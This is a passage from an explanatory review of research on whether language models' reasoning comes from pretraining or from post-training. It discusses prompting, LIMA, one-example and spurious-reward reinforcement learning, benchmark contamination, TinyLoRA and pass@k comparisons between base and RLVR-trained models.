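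Zhang and colleagues got much smaller gains than Karan and Du. On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. Across three models, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the RLVR gain. Their baseline sampled at a fairly low temperature, which already captures some of the benefit. That explains only part of the difference, because Karan and Du's method still recovers 61% and 70% of the RLVR gain when measured from their low-temperature scores. Differences in the models and RLVR training may explain the rest.

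Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling did not meaningfully improve on greedy decoding for either Qwen3 model they tested on AIME 2024 and 2025. RLVR scored 6 to 14 points higher than power sampling. Long solutions were a particular problem. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. With these settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the test can't show whether a better search would have found more solutions. But the evidence that sampling can match reinforcement learning comes mostly from problems of moderate difficulty.

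### How much the prompt and the sampler contribute

Someone who holds that pretraining is insufficient for reasoning could reply that the reasoning in these experiments does not come entirely from the base model. The model might learn the method from worked examples in the prompt, and a sampler might add a kind of deliberation that the model lacks.

The objection that the prompt supplies the method is weak for school arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues tested several phrases on text-davinci-002, which scored 17.7% on MultiArith without one. Starting the answer with "First," raised the score to 77.3%, while "Don't think. Just feel." left it at 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" lowered it to 15.5%. The word "First" contains no arithmetic, so it can only have prompted the model to use a method it already had. Text-davinci-002 was tuned, but the untuned PaLM also improved. Its GSM8K score rose from 12.5%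 to 43.0% with "Let's think step by step" and to 56.9% with worked examples, so the phrase alone produced about two-thirds of the gain that worked examples did.

The reply is stronger for unfamiliar tasks. Wang and Zhou tried a puzzle in which the model must keep track of several people's statements to work out who is lying. They conclude that the usual worked examples teach the model to record who is truthful after each statement, and that the model mostly imitates this pattern. Learning a procedure from a few examples is a valuable ability that pretraining produced, but it is less than general reasoning, which would include finding the procedure.

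The samplers described here choose outputs by the base model's own probabilities and never use an answer key, unlike pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it scored best, so the tests had some influence on the method, but any value above 2 worked about as well. Computation contributes more than this tuning. A model that needs nine times as many tokens to reach an answer has the ability in a less usable form than one that reaches it on the first attempt.

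Zhang and colleagues also tested how much simple rules could improve the base model's performance on AIME. Their RLVR model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. The exact share is uncertain, because making it begin with "Alright, I" raised the rate to only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

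The trained model also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, its success rate fell to 4.5%. The base model can evidently continue from a well-timed check, but a fixed rule does not time the checks well. On hard problems, part of what training adds may be the ability to check at the right time. None of the prompts or samplers in these experiments elicited that ability from the base model.

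### What the base models had read

If a base model can reason without any change to its weights, post-training isn't the source of that ability. The ability still may not come from ordinary text, because developers now add chat transcripts and worked reasoning to the training data before post-training starts. Training on long solutions in effect gives a model the demonstrations that used to come in supervised fine-tuning.

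The "Alright" result may be an example. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and others, who describe such openings as cues from the training data. If Qwen3's pretraining text contained many careful solutions that began with "Alright", the word would make another careful solution more likely. RLVR would then have trained the model to select a style of reasoning that somebody had deliberately put into the data, possibly by generating the solutions with an earlier tuned model.

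Test questions in the training data are a particular problem for power sampling because it searches for probable text, so it tends to find memorised solutions, which are likely to be highly probable.

These problems affect the older results less. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Google released PaLM in 2022, both before ChatGPT's transcripts spread across the web. Kojima and colleagues note that neither company published the details of its training data, which could well have included worked solutions from textbooks and homework sites, but people wrote those solutions for one another. PaLM's jump from 12.5% to 43.0% is thus better evidence of what models can learn from ordinary text than a much higher score from a Qwen model, although the problems were easier.

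The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions, so researchers could now run a cleaner test by comparing the model before and after mid-training, using the same prompts and samplers. If the version trained only on the broad first mix already solved competition problems with a suitable prompt, the worked reasoning added later could not explain that ability. If the model solved them only after mid-training, the ability would probably have come from the added text.

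## How little training is enough to make a base model useful

Prompts and samplers can get some reasoning out of a base model without changing its weights. Researchers have also tried changing the weights very slightly, since a small change has little room to add new abilities. Depending on the experiment, "small" refers to the number of training examples, the part of the network that changes, or the size of the change in bits.

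### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning it to be an assistant mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of good examples should be enough for this tuning.

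"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. The set has about 750,000 tokens, somewhat more than InstructGPT's demonstrations, so it is small mainly in its number of prompts. People's preferences still had some influence, because readers had voted for the Stack Exchange answers.

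Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These assistants had different base models, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF. In a fairer comparison, LIMA usually did better than a model tuned from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples.

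The most persuasive result is about conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training set and tuned the base model again. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse unless it had mostly learned to already.

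But the workers judged which response was better overall, and they could miss mistakes in a fluent one. In one sample conversation in *LIMA*, the model writes a story in which Buzz Aldrin steps onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. The story reads well, and someone who did not remember the order would have no reason to mark it down. Mistakes in reasoning are often harder to catch, because the reader has to redo the work.

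### Good style and wrong answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, show how large this problem can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the less accurate LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time.

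People might have checked the sums more carefully than GPT-4o did. But Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another. GPT-4o also judged better on questions that require combining several facts, preferring the more accurate copy 57% of the time and the LIMA copy 20%.

Zhou and colleagues had found that using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve a smaller model's responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy instead, and it kept rising. On mathematics, code, instruction following and multi-step questions, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

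P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, say, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The law has to fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

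This is good evidence that a few examples do not bring out everything tuning can achieve. It is weaker evidence that the later examples taught new reasoning because, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also learn to apply a method more consistently. The study also does not separate formatting errors from reasoning errors very cleanly. GPT-4o labelled the errors, and in mathematics the total number of mistakes correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors as with reasoning errors (r² of 0.93 against 0.98).

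One of their side results favours the elicitation view. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% correctly, and 32% after tuning on multi-step questions that contained no newer information. The tuning could not have taught it the news, so it must have become better at recalling or guessing from what it had already read.

### Changing only the output layer

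A language model's last step is the output layer, a matrix that converts the network's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained a change to this matrix in Llama-2 base models, keeping everything else frozen, so that the models' predictions would match those of Llama-2-Chat, the tuned version. Such a change can make an answer more likely to open with "To find", but it does not alter how the network combines earlier tokens. They call whatever the change captures "superficial knowledge".

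This was enough to reduce toxic and harmful responses to zero, as in the chat models. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for its chat version. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4% for its chat version. The output layer therefore accounted for a little over half of the chat models' gain in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues use a bakery bill to illustrate what the base model still lacked with the new output layer. It set out the steps correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves a model's ability to reason and integrate context.

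The gap in the averages is real, but it depends on a narrow definition of "superficial". Learning a habit such as checking each line before going on might require changes earlier in the network without adding any new knowledge of arithmetic. Changing only the output layer is also not a small change in every sense, since that layer has about 131 million parameters in Llama-2-7B.

### The length of the shortest program

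It is difficult to compare a thousand examples with a change to one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure both in bits. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

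C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the same quantity when the program can also use a model whose weights, θ, do not count towards the program's length. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program on their own but only a short one if the program can call a pretrained model.

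Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs of three kinds:

- A prompt program stores some text and puts it in front of every question.
- A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers.
- A parameter program stores a set of extra weights and adds them to the model.

The length includes the Python script and everything it stores, but not standard software libraries. Stored text is compressed with the model itself, so a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model already predicts with high probability therefore adds very little to the length.

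They applied this to Olmo 3 and to SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. They used the version of each model from the end of the first pretraining stage, so the worked reasoning that developers add in mid-training cannot explain the results. With no help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, its stored text took only about 650 bits, the same space as 80 characters of uncompressed text.

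Higher scores required much longer programs. The same model reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file, and even the longest programs barely improved on that. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, all the models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, compared with tens of terabytes of pretraining data.

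As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to Olmo 3 7B with random weights. The best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Fine-tuning data alone was therefore not enough to produce the ability to solve these math problems.

### What post-training did to program length

SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it. The program needed to reach the best score also became far shorter. Before post-training, performance levelled off only when the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much simpler to reach.

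However, the figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits is probably far too high. It is about enough to store three billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program is in effect a complete new copy of the model. The data that produced those weights takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should do about as well at less than a thousandth of the length. Olmo 3 7B is a better guide. Before post-training, it needed 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and post-training reduced that requirement by a factor of about 500.

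Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is an upper bound. An untried prompt might do better with fewer bits. Nobody can measure how long a program for GSM8K would have to be without a model either, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not report how much information a model contains about the task. They also note that the post-training of both models included GSM8K's training problems. Some of the reduction in program length would therefore not carry over to a test that post-training had not covered.

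The framework of Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly answers the earlier critics. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, they argue that reaching a very high target may require any amount of information, so performance need not level off after a few examples. This is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim than that of Zhou and colleagues, who held that almost all of a model's capabilities come from pretraining. A short program for reaching 72% does not show where the rest of the performance would come from. The reply to Chen and colleagues is stronger. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. If a short prompt can bring out an ability, the failure of an output-layer change does not show that the ability was missing.

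### How many bits away is "usable"?

On this measure, the less someone has to add to a base model, the more usable it is. Olmo 3 32B needed about 545 added bytes to solve most school mathematics problems. For this model and task, the insufficiency claim is hard to defend unless "usable" means answering a plain question with no help.

Program length does not measure the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings for most of their methods and kept the best results, which an ordinary user would not do. Post-training does this work once for all users. A base model can therefore be very awkward to use even when it lacks only a few hundred bytes of information.

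The definition also doesn't count the time a program takes to run, so AlphaZero would be a short program despite all its practice. A short program is therefore good evidence that a model already had an ability only if the program does little training of its own, which is true of a prompt.

The definition also allows a different program for each task. A model with usable *general* reasoning should need only one short program for many kinds of problem, including some that the program's author had not considered. LIMA's examples and the fixed URIAL prompt are attempts at such a program, but they helped little with mathematics in Chen and colleagues' tests. Llama-2-13B scored 11.4% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's data and 17.7% with URIAL, while the chat model scored 32.4%. For this older model, at least, learning to behave like an assistant was not enough to match the chat model in mathematics.

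### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set for RLVR to a single problem. They copied it 128 times to fill a batch, sampled eight answers for each copy, and rewarded those that matched the stored answer. Training on this problem raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

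Another problem that worked well asks for the wind's speed, given its pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The stored answer was 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong result that the model gave only 6% of the time. The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from this answer.

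Wang and colleagues chose their best problems after a trial run on all 1,209, but the choice does not seem to have mattered much. Training on nearly any one of the problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

The model trained on only one problem, but it wrote 1,024 answers at every step, or about two million over a run of 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on that problem was close to 100% before step 100, yet its test scores kept improving long afterwards. The model could therefore have developed some ability through practice, as AlphaZero did.

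Other results suggest that much of the gain has a simpler explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its choice of tokens, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on the best problem. They attribute much of the improvement from some problems to corrected formatting, and found the same for training on the full set. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of research on reinforcement learning. They argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model without that training when it is given a standard prompt with worked examples.

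Training on one mathematics problem also helped outside mathematics, raising Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) describes gains in physics, chemistry and biology from a single carefully chosen problem. Wang and colleagues also report substantial improvements for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already tuned. But when other researchers tried the method on a wider range of models, it seldom worked outside the Qwen family.

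### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 (also written MATH500).

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
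| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers could still teach a model something, since many of them were close to the right ones and came from mostly sound working, but rewards assigned at random cannot. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm, GRPO, under which an update stops counting once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100% without reaching it, but decreases stop counting below 72%. Random pushes in both directions therefore tend to make common choices even more common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, chance determined whether a run improved or got worse.

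Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it did not. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to more than 90%.

The same model improved by 15 points without any training when Shao and colleagues made it begin with "Let's solve this using Python." They report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised its score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Random rewards raised it only slightly more, so the original 49.4% was a poor measure of what the model could do. Shao and colleagues write in a 2026 revision of their paper that large gains from random rewards do not necessarily mean the model has become more capable.

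Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but they appear to have done more than that. Code use later declined as the model became more accurate in ordinary language, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning.

### Outside the Qwen family

Spurious rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo 2 models, and often made them worse. Most of these models never wrote code, so the training had no helpful behavior to strengthen.

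OLMo2-7B-SFT is an exception. It wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but those solutions were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its solutions in ordinary language. Rewarding it for the required format alone made it worse. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the format only in answers without Python, its score rose by 8.9 points. That reward also did not depend on whether the answers were right. The principle seems to apply beyond Qwen, but the habit that has to change depends on the model.

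In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for Qwen's gains, that its training data already contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

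Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Its accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards, showed no reliable gain with random rewards, and fell quickly when wrong answers were rewarded. They conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work.

The AIME results support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the truncated problems from the 2024 competition and none from 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the model's 2024 score by 10.2 points, while no weak or spurious reward changed its 2025 score by more than 4.5 points, which is between one and two problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes much of the effect to memorised answers.

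Contamination probably does not explain everything. Long sums with fractions and powers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. The model seems to have learned a method from many similar examples, one it could apply only to problems that resembled them.

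### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited the size of the update to the model. TinyLoRA, their method, computes the strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices, combines them using fixed random numbers, and trains only a few multipliers, which many layers can share. With 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, the update takes up 26 bytes.

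Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think fine-tuning did worse because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including irrelevant ones, while a reward provides at most one bit of information per answer, all of it about whether the answer is correct.

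Part of the 15-point gain comes from how they tested the starting model. In another of their comparisons, which used a baseline from earlier work, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The evidence is more convincing when harder tests are included. The average across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained, so 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the full gain.

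This is stronger evidence for the elicitation view than the small amount of information in human rankings. AlphaZero could turn a little feedback into a great deal of skill because it had millions of parameters to store what it learned from practice. However long the training lasts, an update of 208 bits (26 bytes) can only select one of 2²⁰⁸ variants of the starting model, and 26 bytes is far too little to write down the rules of long division. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a style, perhaps one of writing longer answers.

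But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the knowledge may have come partly from its earlier post-training. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the only model in the main comparison not labeled instruction-tuned, needed more trained parameters. Training 196 parameters achieved 29% of the gain from full training, and training 392, which still take up less than a kilobyte, achieved 70%.

Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Yet Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, or one kilobyte, so small updates can work in models other than Qwen. These Llama models had also been instruction-tuned, and nobody has yet shown that training 500 parameters would improve a Llama base model as much.

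## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

RLVR should teach reasoning better than RLHF does because it rewards correct answers directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes RLHF as effective for making models helpful and harmless but ill-suited to reasoning. Experiments with RLVR are therefore a stronger test of whether reinforcement learning can give a model reasoning abilities it did not gain in pretraining.

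If RLVR mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, RLHF is unlikely to do more, except perhaps in subjects such as law, where people can judge an argument but no program can check it. If RLVR does add abilities, text prediction had not taught the model those abilities, and the conclusion of the insufficiency claim becomes more likely. But the evidence for that conclusion would come from the RLVR experiments, and it would not strengthen the argument from GPT-3's need for human feedback.

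### Measuring what a model can solve in k tries

Much of the dispute depends on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible sets of k answers contains at least one correct answer:

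pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and two are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them include only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Pass@1 is 20%, the ordinary success rate. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

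Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring how many it can solve at all. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other. In the earlier two-problem example, the tuned model had the higher pass@1, at 45% against the base model's 30%, but the base model had the higher pass@2, at 51% against 49.5%.

### Base models catch up when they get more tries

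In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal on real benchmarks. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by RLVR without supervised fine-tuning first. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems to AIME 2024. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 tries at each of the hardest problems.

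The RLVR versions were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, even an RLVR model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

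Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
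| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

At 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, the model made about 460,000 attempts over the whole run, or 230 for each training problem. If the base model failed a problem 256 times in a row, training would probably have produced few or no correct answers to learn from. The model could have learned to solve such problems only by carrying over a skill from easier ones, and the falling pass@256 gives no sign that it did so to any significant extent. Most of the improvement after step 150 was also specific to the training problems, where pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points, compared with only 3.2 on new problems.

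The evidence that RLVR failed to widen the range of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model, but every score was above 96%, which left little room for a difference.

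Another of their tests used perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token penalty. Under the base model, the RLVR model's solutions to two AIME problems had low perplexity, similar to the perplexity of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the base model could already have produced the RLVR model's solutions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that a low KL divergence is. If two solutions are each 1,000 tokens long, one can be a trillion times less probable than the other and have a perplexity less than 3% higher.

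*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed 29 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding but solved them after reinforcement learning. Before the training, its success rate on these problems was already 23.5% with one sampled answer per problem, 78% with eight, and 100% with 64.

Yue and colleagues found that one kind of training, called distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well ahead of the base model as k increased. Distillation is next-token prediction on another model's text, so in this comparison text prediction, not reinforcement learning, added abilities. The insufficiency claim would lead one to expect almost the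 reverse. But as with Nemotron-Cascade, some of the methods the distilled model learned may have come from DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough tries, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries.

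Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models seem to catch up because pass@k also counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RLVR model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k up to k = 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

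The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model could produce a sound solution within a few tries, and there was no difference on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to that benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, since the RLVR training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems themselves. They acknowledge that it makes mistakes. It was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it could also be biased towards the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

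Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to the problems their models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with correct reasoning in at least one solution, compared with 23 out of 25 for the RLVR model. On AIME 2024, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found correct reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the RLVR model's six. Lucky answers were therefore no more of a problem for the base model than for the trained one, but the samples were very small, and the models were smaller than the ones Wen and colleagues tested.

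Code is a better test because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, but the results on code are also mixed. Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal on code, but the models in those experiments had been through instruction tuning or distillation before the reinforcement learning, so the results are not about base models. Wen and colleagues also cite Chen and others, who found that RLVR improved pass@k for k up to 1,024 and that the gap on recent programming contest problems did not close.

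Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose the model reasons correctly in 30% of its attempts. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.49 here. Attempts with correct reasoning then score about +1.0 on average and those with flawed reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more frequent without checking the reasoning itself.

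This works only if flawed reasoning is less likely than correct reasoning to give the right answer. If flawed reasoning often succeeds, RLVR can reinforce it, and Wen and colleagues suggest that human feedback may then be needed to correct the model. The argument also starts from a model that sometimes reasons correctly. It explains how RLVR strengthens good reasoning, which is already part of the elicitation view, but not how a model could acquire a kind of reasoning it never used before.

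### Longer training and better-chosen problems

In *ProRL* (2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu and others argued that RLVR may not have run for long enough in earlier experiments. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that those experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model could properly explore. After longer training, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

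In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training made pass@256 worse, but the training repeated the same 2,000 mathematics problems, a kind of repetition Liu and others had warned about. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives a reason not to trust short runs. One model seemed to have stopped improving at 30.0% accuracy, but another 2,000 training steps raised this to 40.8%. Right answers counted even if they were in the wrong format, so the gain did not come only from better formatting. It could still have come from the model more reliably giving solutions it could already produce.

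Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when reinforcement learning fails to add abilities, the choice of training problems is to blame. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all of them fail. With ordinary RLVR, the model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its range.

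Their remedy has three rounds. In each, they give the current model up to 256 tries at every training problem and sort the problems by how soon a correct answer appears. They then fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems it rarely or never solves. Finally, they run ordinary RLVR on a selection that usually leaves out the easiest problems. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the remedy raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5.

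The teacher's solutions make the result hard to interpret. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues do not report how well a model does after learning from the teacher alone. The teacher provided only a few dozen solutions, but they were for the problems where they would help most.

Some of the scores are also puzzling. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, starts at 0% on AIME 2024 in this experiment and reaches only 16.7% with 256 tries. Some feature of the test, such as a length limit, may have lowered its scores, in which case training could have helped it work within the limit. Cai and colleagues also report two different scores for the final Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on AIME 2025 with 256 tries. The score is 63.3% in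 one table and 53.3%, the same as before training, in another. The experiment is a reasonable demonstration that a little teaching helps RLVR start on hard problems, but it is weak evidence that RLVR alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

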